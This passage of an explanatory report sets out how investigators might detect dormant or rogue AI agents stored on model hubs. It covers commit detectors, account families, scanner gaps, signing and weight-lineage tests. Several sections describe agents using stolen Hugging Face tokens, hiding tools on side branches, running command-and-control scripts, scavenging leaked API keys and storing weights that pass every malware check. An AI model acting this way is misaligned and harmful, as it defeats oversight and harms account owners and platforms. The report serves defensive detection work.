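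RABBIT's model also needs many actions to classify an account reliably. It misclassified 25% of accounts when given only their latest eight actions, and its error rate stayed below 10% only with 107 or more. An account that exists to store one agent might never perform more than a handful of actions, so these tools are least reliable for the accounts most relevant to this search.

### How researchers count AI agents

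Unlike older bots, AI coding agents write varied messages and often work through a developer's own account. Researchers who study them have therefore largely switched from general bot detectors to lists of traces that particular agents leave.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace: dedicated bot accounts, standard phrases in commit messages, tool names that software adds to developers' author names, and settings files such as CLAUDE.md. A search for bot accounts alone would have found 28,154 (3.3%) of the 850,157 commits the paper attributed to Claude Code.

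Traces can also be misleading. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) publishes its full list of detection rules, and one of them accepts any co-author whose name contains "claude" or "devin", so it would also match a human with either name. Settings files are even weaker evidence, because they show only that someone prepared a project for an agent. Khosravani and Mockus found commits by Claude in 63.6% of the projects that had Claude settings files.

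Another large source is *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a dataset of 932,791 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) by five agents in 116,211 repositories. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), Li, Zhang and Hassan identified the agents through bot accounts, labels that the agents' platforms add, and commit records.

Khosravani and Mockus compared the two datasets and found almost opposite pictures:

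| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the repository search |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

The periods differ somewhat, but the main reason is how people use the tools. Codex usually submits its work as a pull request, which many projects then merge as a single new commit that no longer names the agent. Claude Code usually commits directly. A searcher who checked only pull requests or only commits would miss nearly all the work of one very common agent.

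### How much activity comes from AI agents

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that 15 to 19% of GitHub projects contained traces of a coding agent in mid-October 2025. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate of 22 to 29% for February 2026, based on a sample of more than 120,000 repositories. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) applied their earlier detection rules to new projects and found that adoption was more than twice as high as in their previous sample. Their sampling tool tracks only projects with at least 10 stars, so the result may not hold for the many repositories with fewer.

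A project counts as an adopter even if an agent wrote very little of it, so agents' share of commits is much lower than the adoption rate. In projects with at least one detected agent commit, Khosravani and Mockus attributed 1.6% of commits to AI agents in December 2025 and 6.7% in March 2026, leaving out older kinds of bot.

These are all minimum figures. At its peak, that study detected just over 320,000 commits a month from the agents it covered, while GitHub counted 1.4 billion commits of all kinds in April 2026. GitHub's total may include private repositories, and the study's collection is incomplete. Even so, the gap is too large to treat the detected commits as a count of all agent activity.

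### Commits that do not name an agent

A tool's settings determine whether an agent's commits name the agent. Claude Code lets users replace the standard attribution text, Cursor lets them turn attribution off, and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor changed its default for Copilot in three consecutive releases. Missing attribution is therefore normal and is not evidence of concealment.

In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can recognise agent commits without these signatures. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established repositories, removed the text that identified an agent, and trained detectors on what was left. They tested each detector on repositories it had not been trained on.

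The best detector on the full test set compares the words in the commit message and the changed code. Given one random agent commit and one random human commit, it scores the agent's higher about 86% of the time. But agents wrote only 5.9% of the commits, and 33% of the commits it flagged were by agents. Among 100,000 commits with the same share of agent commits, it would flag about 8,800, of which roughly 2,900 would be by agents and 5,900 would be labeled human. It would miss the other 3,000 or so agent commits.

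Some of those apparent false alarms may be correct, because "human" in this study only means that the researchers found no sign of AI help. Ghaleb (2026) found in *AgenTag* that at least 5% of the pull requests AIDev labels as human disclose help from an agent. Horikawa and colleagues describe a case that nobody could settle, in which a maintainer closed an 8,770-line contribution as probably AI-generated and the contributor replied that AI had only provided autocompletion.

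Most of the detectors' success came from message length. In a typical repository, Claude Code's messages had a median of 73 words, compared with 10 for human messages. Among commits of similar size from the same repository and month, the best detector ranked a Claude Code commit above a human one only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The same detector did even worse when its training data contained no commits by Claude Code, ranking that agent's commits correctly 52% of the time. A detector based on message length and change size did so 70% of the time. Both results suggest that an agent running on custom software would be hard to detect, since no training set would include its commits.

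Ghaleb's results look much better, with an F1 score of 0.89 for telling AI pull requests from human ones on a balanced test. But a pull request usually contains more writing than a commit, and a balanced test avoids the difficulty of finding agents when they are a small minority. The 97.2% score in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) is for the easier task of identifying which of five known agents wrote a pull request.

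A file store on a model hub provides little evidence for these detectors. Hugging Face's upload software adds a short standard commit message when the user doesn't write one, so an agent and a student could both leave the same message.

### Looking for an accountable owner

Even a perfect detector of automated management would mostly find developers using Claude Code or Copilot. It matters more to a searcher whether an identifiable person or organisation knows what the account is doing and can stop it. A busy account that a company openly runs with agents passes this test, while an account with one upload and no traceable owner fails it, as do many accounts that people have abandoned.

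| Warning sign | Ordinary explanation | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| An orphaned account, whose owner has left, keeps uploading | The owner forgot about a scheduled job | The platform contacts the owner or finds the job's token |
| An established account suddenly uploads unfamiliar material, as it might after a token theft | The owner started a new project | The owner confirms or denies the upload |
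| Several accounts upload similar files at the same times | They belong to a class or a company team | The organisation confirms that it runs them |

None of the detectors described above was tested on these signs, so the signs' error rates are unknown. The signs are also more useful for active accounts. If an orphaned account still uploads every night, something must be triggering the uploads, but a silent account could contain either a dormant agent or someone's abandoned project.

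Signs of human supervision also need checking. An agent can answer a message or fill in a profile, and a reviewer's approval no longer implies that a person read the work. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites research in which automated review had overtaken human review in repositories that adopt coding agents. Confirmation of the account through an organisation's own website or staff is more convincing, because someone who controlled only the account could not arrange it.

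Token theft is the hardest of these cases because the account has a real owner who may know nothing about the upload. The people whose Hugging Face tokens OpenAI's agents used in July could all have had genuine public profiles. The investigator therefore has to find out who authorised the upload, and only the platform can see which token the uploader used.

### Accounts that act together

Groups of accounts can be easier to detect than single ones because their actions can match too closely to be chance. Research on fake GitHub stars is the best-known example. A star is a public bookmark and a measure of popularity, and some people buy stars to make a project look trustworthy. He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, searched an archive of public activity for accounts that did almost nothing except give a star, and for groups of accounts that starred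 many of the same repositories at around the same times.

The word "suspected" in the title matters because the researchers could not ask every account holder. Most of the repositories they flagged later disappeared from GitHub, which supports the method but does not prove each case. The first pattern would also match a new user who joins GitHub to star a friend's project. The group pattern is stronger evidence because many accounts would have to make the same choices repeatedly to match it.

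Searchers could look for the same kind of coordination in uploads, such as the matching daily totals of the four npm accounts. But the method depends on repeated, matching actions, so it could miss a dormant agent, which needs only one account and one upload.

### The account families of July 2026

Outside researchers who traced the attack on Hugging Face found at least two families of accounts that the agents had used. The first consisted of newpc360 and newpcQQ. The second had three accounts, each with the username "user-" followed by eight apparently random letters. Their display names were "fmt085-research", "fmt085-research-r4" and "Research Runner".

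| Evidence | What it showed afterwards | What it could have shown at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Which accounts probably belonged together | Very little, because the names were unusual but harmless |
| File and commit labels | Many scripts had "c2" in their names, short for "command and control" | A reason to look more closely, although C2 is also a level of language proficiency |
| Timing | Hours of rapid, automated uploads | A program at work, which is common on the hub |
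| Cross-references | One account's script sent its results to the other account | A direct link, for anyone who read the script |

The cross-reference is the strongest of these. A script in a newpc360 repository sent its output to a repository under newpcQQ, so the link did not depend on similar names. A searcher could have found it during the attack, but only by reading the files. Legitimate projects also send results from one repository to another, and nobody knows how often they do so between two personal accounts.

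The two repositories that HiddenLayer recovered were public throughout the attack, so anyone watching them could have seen the tools arrive. A new object appeared every 57 seconds on average. That pace suggests automation, but an ordinary script uploading a large dataset one file at a time could produce the same pace.

One script that the researchers recovered checked a file on Hugging Face for new instructions about every seven seconds for up to six hours, making up to around 3,000 requests from each machine. Hugging Face's logs would contain those requests, along with the token and network address behind them. Outsiders might at most have noticed a rise in the download count.

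All of these signs appeared after the agents had begun using the repositories, so activity records could have helped someone interrupt the attack but could hardly have predicted it. The signs also leave some doubt about who was involved. The researchers could not tell whether the two families came from separate agents or from different phases of one operation. They also found that a human security researcher had publicly experimented with a similar technique on Hugging Face, so a search for that technique would have flagged this person too.

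The agents also used the official Hugging Face account, which would have passed any check of its age or reputation. Their files were on a separate branch, a parallel version of the dataset, so a searcher who opened only the main version would not have seen them. To tell from the account records that the upload was unauthorised, someone at Hugging Face would have had to notice the unusual use of a staff member's token and ask its owner.

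## What platform malware and secret scanners check, and what they pass over

Hugging Face scans every file its users upload for malware and exposed credentials, whoever controls the account. Most agent state contains neither, so an agent's weights, prompts and notes could pass every check and remain on the site, marked as clean, for years.

### How Hugging Face checks an upload

Hugging Face itself runs three scans on each new commit. The antivirus program ClamAV looks for known malware, picklescan inspects a risky type of Python file, and TruffleHog searches for passwords, tokens and keys. Three partner companies add their own results.

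The risky files use a format called pickle, the default for model weights in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding stored data, and those instructions can also run other code on the computer that loads the file. The scan reads the instructions without running them and lists the outside functions they refer to, called imports. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that this is "not 100% foolproof", because the company maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis.

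| Check | What it looks for | What happens after a hit |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | Known malware | Visitors see a warning |
| picklescan | Suspicious imports in pickle files | The site highlights the import beside the file |
| Protect AI | Any code that could run when someone loads or uses a model | The model page shows a label and links to a report |
| JFrog | Code in model files that seems malicious after analysis | The site shows the result |
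| VirusTotal | Malware | The file's page shows the result and links to a public report |
| TruffleHog | Passwords, tokens and keys | The uploader gets an email if the key works |

The checks overlap more than they used to. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has extended it to detect dangerous code in common model files, including pickles. VirusTotal's results are also fairly new to the site; VirusTotal (2025) announced the arrangement that October.

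According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a file may have no badge because it is still waiting for its scan, which can take a few minutes, or because the scan failed. A searcher who relies on these results should therefore count files without a badge separately from files with a clean one.

### Warnings and blocks

Hugging Face's documentation describes warnings for all of these checks but no automatic block. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes the warning as "a little tag" next to the file. Some companies block flagged models on their own networks. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* describes automatic blocking for paying customers, and JFrog sells a filter that stops downloads of high-risk models. Neither product removes the file from the hub.

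Hugging Face's staff can disable a repository, but that may happen only after many people have downloaded it. In May 2026 a repository posing as an OpenAI release appeared on the site's trending list with a script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows. It had over 200,000 downloads by the time Hugging Face removed it, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026). HiddenLayer, an outside company, had identified the malicious code.

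Secret scanning comes closer to automatic enforcement. If a Hugging Face token belonging to an organisation on the Enterprise plan appears in a public repository or bucket, Hugging Face cancels it immediately. For other working keys, Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* describes only an email alert, which users can turn off. TruffleHog tests whether a key works by trying it with the service that issued it. This test can fail because of a network error, so a working key may not trigger an email.

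The email also goes to the wrong person for this search. If an agent runs the account, the warning may reach only the agent, or nobody. If the agent stole the account, the real owner might get an email about a repository they have never seen, which would be a useful clue.

### GitHub, PyPI and npm

GitHub provides free secret scanning on public repositories and alerts the owner to what it finds. It can also block an upload that contains a recognisable key, but the uploader can override this.

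Package registries have stronger reasons to block, because installation tools run package code on people's computers, often automatically. Since July 2026, npm has held back new packages until a malware scan finishes. PyPI's administrators can quarantine a suspect project while they investigate, which prevents people from installing it. For an investigator, quarantine is better than immediate deletion because the files are still there to examine.

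Unwanted material still reaches the platforms despite these measures. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports that attackers used 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces and 1,559 GitHub repositories to promote fake game cheats. One of the installers contained password-stealing software.

### Scan counts and false alarms

Most of the published figures come from companies that sell scanners. JFrog (2025) reviewed other scanners' warnings on Hugging Face. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* describes a search of public datasets by Truffle Security, which makes TruffleHog. The last row of the table is from ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), a second-hand account of a scan by malspark, a security research site.

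| Who measured | When | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Up to 1 April 2025 | 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories | 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models |
| JFrog | March 2025 | All models marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning | More than 96% were false alarms |
| JFrog | March 2025 | Models marked "suspicious" | Over 28,000, including one with 3 million downloads a month |
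| Truffle Security | 2026 | 187 million files in about 815,000 datasets | 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets |
| malspark | 26 November 2026 | 3,273,389 model repositories | 5 malicious models |

JFrog's 96% figure for false alarms depends on what counts as a false alarm. JFrog counts a warning as false if the code in the file is harmless. Protect AI treats any code that can run as unsafe, whatever its purpose, because harmful code can be made to look innocent. By that standard, many of the warnings JFrog counted as false would be correct. JFrog also did the count itself while promoting a competing scanner.

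Still, the two companies agree that a warning usually means the file can run code. Relatively few flagged files are known to be malware. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* adds that some malicious models have no "Dangerous" label. An "unsafe" label is therefore weak evidence of malware and no evidence that a file belongs to an agent.

About 3.7% of the repositories in Protect AI's count had at least one issue. That share can't be combined with JFrog's 96% to estimate the number of malicious models, because the figures cover different scanners and different kinds of warning.

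Only about 670,000 of the 815,000 repositories in Truffle Security's search "finished cleanly", although the company describes the search as covering every public dataset. The other 18% may have had only some of their files scanned, or none. Hugging Face counted over a million datasets at the end of July 2026, so the search also missed many newer ones. Because of these gaps, the number of working credentials it found is a minimum.

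malspark read the chat templates in model files, which are short scripts that arrange each prompt before the model sees it. It examined 572,184 of them without running any. Antivirus and pickle scanners had raised no alert on the five malicious models, and all five were still online the next day. Hugging Face's checks had also given no warning about the second fake model from the ARTEX agent. A clean result is thus imperfect evidence even about malware, which the scanners are meant to find.

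### Why agent state can pass every check

Security companies built these scanners to protect the person who opens a file. Agent state may be harmless to open, so even a perfect malware scanner could correctly report it as safe. Agent state matters because of what someone could do with it later, after adding a model, a key and a computer.

The next table lists the scan results to expect for each part of an agent, based on what the scanners look for. These results are predictions, because none of the scan counts above involved known agent state.

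| Part of the agent state | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or an adapter in safetensors, a format that cannot run code | No alert | The file contains only numbers and a description of how they are arranged |
| Weights in a pickle file | Possibly a warning | The scanners react to the code in the file, as they would with an ordinary model |
| Prompts and memory | No alert | They are plain text |
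| Scaffold | Usually no alert | Most of it is ordinary software, although hacking tools might match known malware |
| Working credentials | An email to the uploader | TruffleHog looks for them |

Hugging Face developed safetensors so that people could share models without the dangers of pickle. It is the safest format for storing weights and the least likely to set off an alert. As more people use it, downloading models will become safer, but malware warnings will be even less useful for finding agents.

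Clean labels on all of a hub's files don't show that the hub contains no agent state, because a dormant agent's weights and notes would get the same labels. Scanners also can't check the text of encrypted files.

### Credentials as a clue

Secret scanning is the existing check most likely to detect part of an agent, and a defender can then have the key cancelled.

Working keys are common on the hub, and most got there by accident. About 0.7% of the datasets in Truffle Security's search contained at least one. Developers had exposed the keys in code, on web pages or in chatbot conversations, and dataset creators then collected that text in bulk. One key that somebody pasted into ChatGPT ended up in 1,131 datasets. Hardly any of these datasets would have anything to do with a dormant agent.

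Checking who owns a key narrows the search. Truffle Security found 787 working Hugging Face tokens and traced most of them. About 700 belonged to people whose text had ended up in someone else's dataset, and 63 had been published by their own owners. An agent that left its own token in its own repository would be in the smaller group. A person could examine those 63 cases one by one, but this method would miss an agent that stored only other people's keys.

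The same search found 11,496 working keys for AI services in 1,210 datasets, including 742 for OpenAI and 26 for Anthropic. Cancelling an agent's key may therefore not keep the agent dormant, because it or its helper could look for a replacement in public data, as the July agents did with Hugging Face tokens. Providers can reduce the supply by searching for exposed keys and cancelling them in bulk, which works even when the owners ignore warning emails. Ayrey thinks ignored warnings are a big part of why so many of the keys still worked.

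### Known files and misplaced programs

A scanner can also compare uploads with a list of known files. If a company discovered that someone had stolen its model, it could give Hugging Face and GitHub the hashes of the weight files, and the platforms could check old and new uploads for exact copies. The hashes reveal nothing about the weights, so the company could share them safely. Investigators could do the same with files from earlier incidents, such as those HiddenLayer collected.

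A match against a list of known files would be strong evidence, and false alarms would be very rare. But the list has to exist first, and it can contain only files that somebody has already seen, so it would not include an agent's private notes.

Researchers publish YARA rules, the search patterns analysts used to find MalTerminal, to catch files that are similar but not identical to known malware. JFrog published two after the ARTEX case, according to ThreatRoundup, and malspark published four. These rules describe particular malware, so they might find the same operator's next upload but would not find an unrelated agent.

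A more general clue is the presence of programs in a repository described as holding only data, like the tools that the July agents left in public datasets. A collection of photographs or medical records has little need for programs, but many datasets exist to teach models to write code and consist almost entirely of programs. The check would therefore have to compare a repository's contents with its description, and it would be least useful where the description is missing.

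### Scan records after the event

Even a malware scan that finds nothing can leave copies of the files that investigators can study without relying on the original repositories. HiddenLayer reports that Hugging Face uploaded all the files from the two repositories HiddenLayer studied to VirusTotal for scanning, and that VirusTotal's subscribers can still get them. VirusTotal may also have some of the 34 objects, out of 544 listed, that HiddenLayer failed to retrieve.

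VirusTotal's collection may include more than the programs that people submit themselves. If Hugging Face also sends it files from ordinary repositories, an analyst could search the collection for the text of an agent's prompts, including prompts no longer on the hub.

It is unclear how much of the hub such a search would cover. VirusTotal's announcement says its results appear on Hugging Face, but not that Hugging Face sends VirusTotal every file. HiddenLayer's statement is about two repositories, so a VirusTotal search that found nothing would be weak evidence about other repositories.

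A VirusTotal report normally gives a file's hashes and the date someone first submitted it. This can help establish when a file was uploaded independently of the commit history, which the owner may have squashed. The date shows that the file existed by then, but not who made it, and an exact copy from another repository would lead to the same report.

Stored scan copies can expose secrets in the scanned files. For example, VirusTotal subscribers could have found the database password from the July repositories. Removing the repository would not have protected the database, so its owner had to change the password.

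### What an added check would involve

None of the scans on Hugging Face's published list looks for agent state, but two surveys of chat templates suggest how a text check could work. malspark went through all the public model repositories and read one small part of each model that had a template. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* started from about 219,000 GGUF files on Hugging Face in January 2026 and looked for templates that differed from the common ones, so nobody had to read thousands of near-identical copies.

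A check for agent state could use the same approach. It would first set aside unmodified files from public frameworks, such as OpenClaw's blank workspace files. It would then search the rest for filled-in memory, dated logs, schedules and keys, and prioritize repositories that contained several of these.

A scan for agent state would match many legitimate repositories. Hugging Face has documentation pages on "Agent Skills" and a "Session Traces Format", so instructions for agents and records of their sessions are accepted on the hub. A match would have to lead to a question about the account's owner, because calling the repository unsafe would usually be wrong.

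TruffleHog already reads every new or changed file on Hugging Face, so searching the same text for a few more patterns should take little extra computing. But a dormant agent's repository may never receive another commit, and a check that covered only new commits would miss whatever the agent had stored before the check began. Hugging Face would therefore also have to scan its old files once.

Truffle Security's scan gives a rough ceiling for that cost. Ayrey says the whole scan cost less than a single top-tier AI key could run up in charges in a month. The highest monthly limit he mentions is $200,000, which would put the scan at no more than about $26 per terabyte. A check for notes and prompts should cost far less, because it could skip the weight files, which take up most of the space.

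Human review would cost more. If the check flagged 1% of the 3.27 million model repositories and each took a reviewer ten minutes, the work would take about 5,500 hours, or roughly three years for one full-time employee, before counting datasets, Spaces or new uploads. A language model could do the first reading for about $410. This assumes 50 kilobytes per repository, or about 12,500 tokens (the word fragments that models process), for a total of some 410 million tokens at $1 per million.

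The 1% is only an assumption, and nobody can set a sensible budget without measuring the actual figure. Hugging Face could run the check on a few thousand randomly chosen repositories, have people review every match, and plant some harmless test agents to see how many the check misses. The trial would be small enough to finish in weeks, and it would supply the missing error rates for the features of stored agents.

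## Checking where a model came from: declared records, signatures and weight comparison

A search for prompts and notes would skip weight files, and malware scanners rarely have a reason to flag them. A searcher who finds 16 gigabytes of weights in a repository with no description still needs to know where they came from. Removing them would achieve little if they are a copy of a published model, but it could permanently stop an agent if no other copy exists.

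| Evidence | Who produces it | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared: model card, base-model tag, licence | The uploader | What the uploader claims | The claim may be missing or false |
| Signed: model signatures, package attestations | Whoever controls an account or a build system | Which account or system signed the files, and that they haven't changed since | An unknown account can sign too |
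| Computed: comparison of weights | Anyone with both sets of weights | Whether two models share an ancestor | It needs the right model to compare with |

### What uploaders declare

On Hugging Face, the base-model tag names the model or models that an upload came from. The site works out whether the upload is a fine-tune (a model that someone has trained further), an adapter, a merge or a quantised version, but the uploader can also set this by hand. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* says that model cards are not required. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which presents a tool for comparing weights, reports that the tag is also optional and that nobody verifies it.

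*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reported that over 60% of Hugging Face models had no information about their parent models. Papers still cite that figure, although the hub has roughly tripled in size since then. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that uploaders had left more than half of the licence and reuse-method fields empty.

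A model card's text may name the base model even when the tag does not. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple program that read each card without its tags and took the first model name it found. That name was the correct base model in 54% of 2,055 cases. The test covered models whose base model was known, so the success rate on undocumented uploads is probably lower.

### How signing works

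A cryptographic signature ties a set of files to an identity. OpenSSF (2025), an industry group for open-source security, has a standard for signing models. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* introduces a free program for doing this, which works as follows:

1. **Hash.** The program calculates a hash of every file in the model and puts the hashes in a list.
2. **Identity.** The signer logs in to an existing account, for example with Google or GitHub, and receives a token that confirms the login.
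3. **Certificate.** Sigstore checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that links the account to a new signing key.
4. **Signature.** The program signs the list of hashes with that key.
5. **Log.** It adds a record of the signature to a public log, which makes later tampering easy to detect.
6. **Check.** Anyone who downloads the model can recalculate the hashes, then check the signature, the signer's identity and the log entry.

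A valid signature proves that the files haven't changed since somebody with control of the account signed them. It does not prove who that person was, how they trained the model or whether the model is safe. Google (2025) says signing guarantees that users can trust a model, but only if nobody has compromised the systems that trained it. A searcher can't assume this about an unknown uploader's systems. An agent with its own account could also produce a valid signature for its weights.

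The log can still help an investigator, because an entry shows that the signed files existed by a certain time and stays in the log after the uploader deletes the repository. However, OpenSSF's standard also lets signers use their own keys without Sigstore, in which case there may be no public entry.

Package registries use a similar record called an attestation, which identifies the code repository a package came from and the automated workflow that built it. npm's version, called provenance, includes the package's name and hash, its source repository and its build instructions, according to GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023). GitHub also offers attestations for other files that its workflows build. npm's website shows an error if the source has disappeared, according to npm's *Viewing package provenance*, so a searcher can spot packages whose owners have deleted or hidden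 their code.

Attestations are especially useful against stolen accounts. A thief who has only an upload token cannot produce the attestation that a project's usual workflow would create. If a project normally publishes attestations and one release lacks them, the owner should investigate. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* argues that missing attestations would have alerted users to malicious releases uploaded directly to PyPI. Martin-Jones reports in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that attestations also helped responders work out what had happened after an attack on the Ultralytics package.

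The figures below come from *Claimed or Attested?* (2026), PyPI's annual review (2025), and one developer's audit, *I audited the top 50 npm packages*.

| What someone counted | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Signed commits in a collection of 5.87 billion | 17.6% | 2026 |
| PyPI uploads through trusted publishing | More than 20% | 2025 |
| Provenance among npm's 50 most downloaded packages | 6 of 50 | April 2026 |

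Trusted publishing lets a build system upload a package without a long-lived token. Attestations depend on trusted publishing, but not every upload made this way has an attestation, so the share of PyPI uploads with attestations may be below 20%. For models, OpenSSF has added signing to NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle. Unsigned uploads are normal on all these platforms, so a missing signature is suspicious only when the owner usually signs.

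### Testing whether two models share an ancestor

Comparing the weights avoids relying on anyone's account of them. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed a test based on the fact that training from scratch starts with random weights, while fine-tuning starts with an existing model's weights. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two models, the null hypothesis is that they are independent:

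H₀: θ₁ ⊥ θ₂

The test uses the order of a model's hidden units, the calculating elements inside each layer. This order is arbitrary, because a developer could renumber the units and move their weights to match without changing the model's answers. Unit 50 in one model would therefore resemble unit 50 in an unrelated model only by chance, but a fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's order.

The simplest version shuffles the units of the first model T times and counts how many shuffled copies are at least as similar to the second model as the original was. If that number is k, the p-value is:

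p = (1 + k) ÷ (T + 1)

A p-value is the probability of seeing at least this much similarity if the models were independent. With 99 shuffles, it cannot fall below 0.01, which is too high for searching a hub. Comparing 3 million uploads with 30 published models would take 90 million tests, and a threshold of 0.01 would produce about 900,000 false matches if none of the pairs were related.

A faster version can produce much smaller p-values:

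1. For one layer, compare the weights of every unit in the first model with those of every unit in the second.
2. Pair the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation, r. Here h is the number of units, and π(i) is the position of the unit paired with unit i:

   r = 1 − 6 Σ(π(i) − i)² ÷ (h(h² − 1))

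4. Calculate t = r√((h − 2) ÷ (1 − r²)). The layer's p-value is the probability that a t-distribution with h − 2 degrees of freedom exceeds this value.
5. Combine the p-values of all L layers with Fisher's method. This compares −2 Σ ln(p) with a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom.

Suppose a layer has four units. If they pair up in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, then r = 1. If the order is 2, 4, 1, 3, the squared differences add up to 10, and r = 1 − 60/60 = 0. Real layers have thousands of units, so even a modest correlation would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

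Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. The table gives some results from the faster version, along with two comparisons of larger models.

| Model | Compared with | Related? | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Llama 2 7B | Yes | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | Yes | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
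| Vicuna 7B v1.1 | Llama 2 7B | No | 0.16 |
| Amber | Llama 2 7B | No | 0.36 |
| Miqu-70B | Llama 2 70B | Yes | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 2 70B | No | 0.57 |

Llemma is a hard case for the test because its additional training used 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2's original training. The test also correctly treated as independent two models that had the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights.

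This version needs the weights of both models, which must have the same architecture, and it assumes that nobody has rearranged the units to disguise a copy. Zhu and colleagues developed a second test for disguised or resized models. It pairs one model's units with the other's twice, each time using a different part of a layer, and checks whether the pairings agree. The units in these two parts must stay in the same order for the model to work. This test identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had probably used to create the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Its results behave like p-values in practice, but this is not mathematically guaranteed.

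Neither test can tell a parent from a child, or either from two models with a common ancestor.

### Other ways to trace a model

An investigator may be able to send prompts to a suspected agent's model without having access to its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test for this situation. It gives two models the same T random prompts and calculates how often they produce the same next token:

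μ = number of prompts with the same next token ÷ T

Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the test also measures how often the suspect agrees with a set of control models. It reports a match only if the suspect agrees significantly more often with the proposed parent than with any control, after correction for multiple comparisons.

On two collections with over 600 models in total, the test achieved 90–95% precision and 80–90% recall with 3,000 prompts per model. Using more prompts revealed more true relationships but also produced more false positives, from similarities that were not due to shared ancestry. The results depend heavily on the choice of controls, and with only four random controls, precision on the more varied collection fell below 10%. For weights on a public hub, Zhu and colleagues' test is more reliable, and its main version does not require running the model.

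Family-tree methods try to establish which model came first. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* found that weights tend to differ more between models that are further apart in a family, and uses those differences to reconstruct the tree. But when *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) tried the method on image models, subtle differences between child models were hard to detect. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) measures how well each model predicts selected text instead of comparing weights, but its benchmark has only 25 trees.

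Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, offer another way to compare weights that also works when someone has rearranged the hidden units. For each block of a model, they multiply the matrices that lead into and out of the hidden units, which makes the order of the units irrelevant. They then subtract a pattern that unrelated models also share:

R = M − (tr(M) ÷ d) × I

M is the product of the matrices, tr(M) is the sum of its diagonal entries, d is its width and I is the identity matrix. The final score is the average similarity of R across matching blocks, close to 1 for related models and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The method calls two models related only if their score is higher than that of every known unrelated model. In a Llama 2 test, it correctly classified three related and seven unrelated public models. With only seven unrelated models, the lowest possible p-value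 would be 1/8, which is far too weak for searching millions of uploads.

### Comparing an unlabelled upload with published families

Suppose the 16-gigabyte repository has no model card or tag, and its configuration file describes a model with 8 billion parameters. The searcher first compares the files' SHA-256 hashes with those of published models. If none match, modelDNA can compare samples of the weights with those of 37 published base models. It reads 100–300 megabytes for a model of about this size and takes about two minutes.

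| Result | Likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Match | A copy of a published model, possibly quantised | The text files beside the weights |
| Match with changes | A fine-tune or merge of published models | Whether anyone has published the same altered version |
| No match | An unknown origin, or a change the tool cannot handle | The model's size and structure, and whether a developer recognises it |

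Only an identical hash proves that nobody has changed the weights. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool classified Nous-Hermes, a fine-tune of Llama 2, as a quantised copy because the training had changed the weights so little. An agent's private alterations could be just as small, so being classified as a copy isn't enough reason to dismiss an upload.

A match with changes is usually innocent, because fine-tuning is one of the main uses of a model hub. The next step is to compare the upload with published fine-tunes of the same base. If it matches one exactly, the agent could also download that altered version again. If the upload is a merge, the tool can estimate the proportions of the models in it. For Monarch-7B, which combines three models in published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool calculated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. An agent could probably rebuild a merge of public models, so removing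 the upload would only delay it.

If no published version matches, the repository may hold the only public copy of the modified weights. They could be a dormant agent's private model or a student's first fine-tune. To tell these apart, the searcher has to check the account and any prompts or notes stored with the weights.

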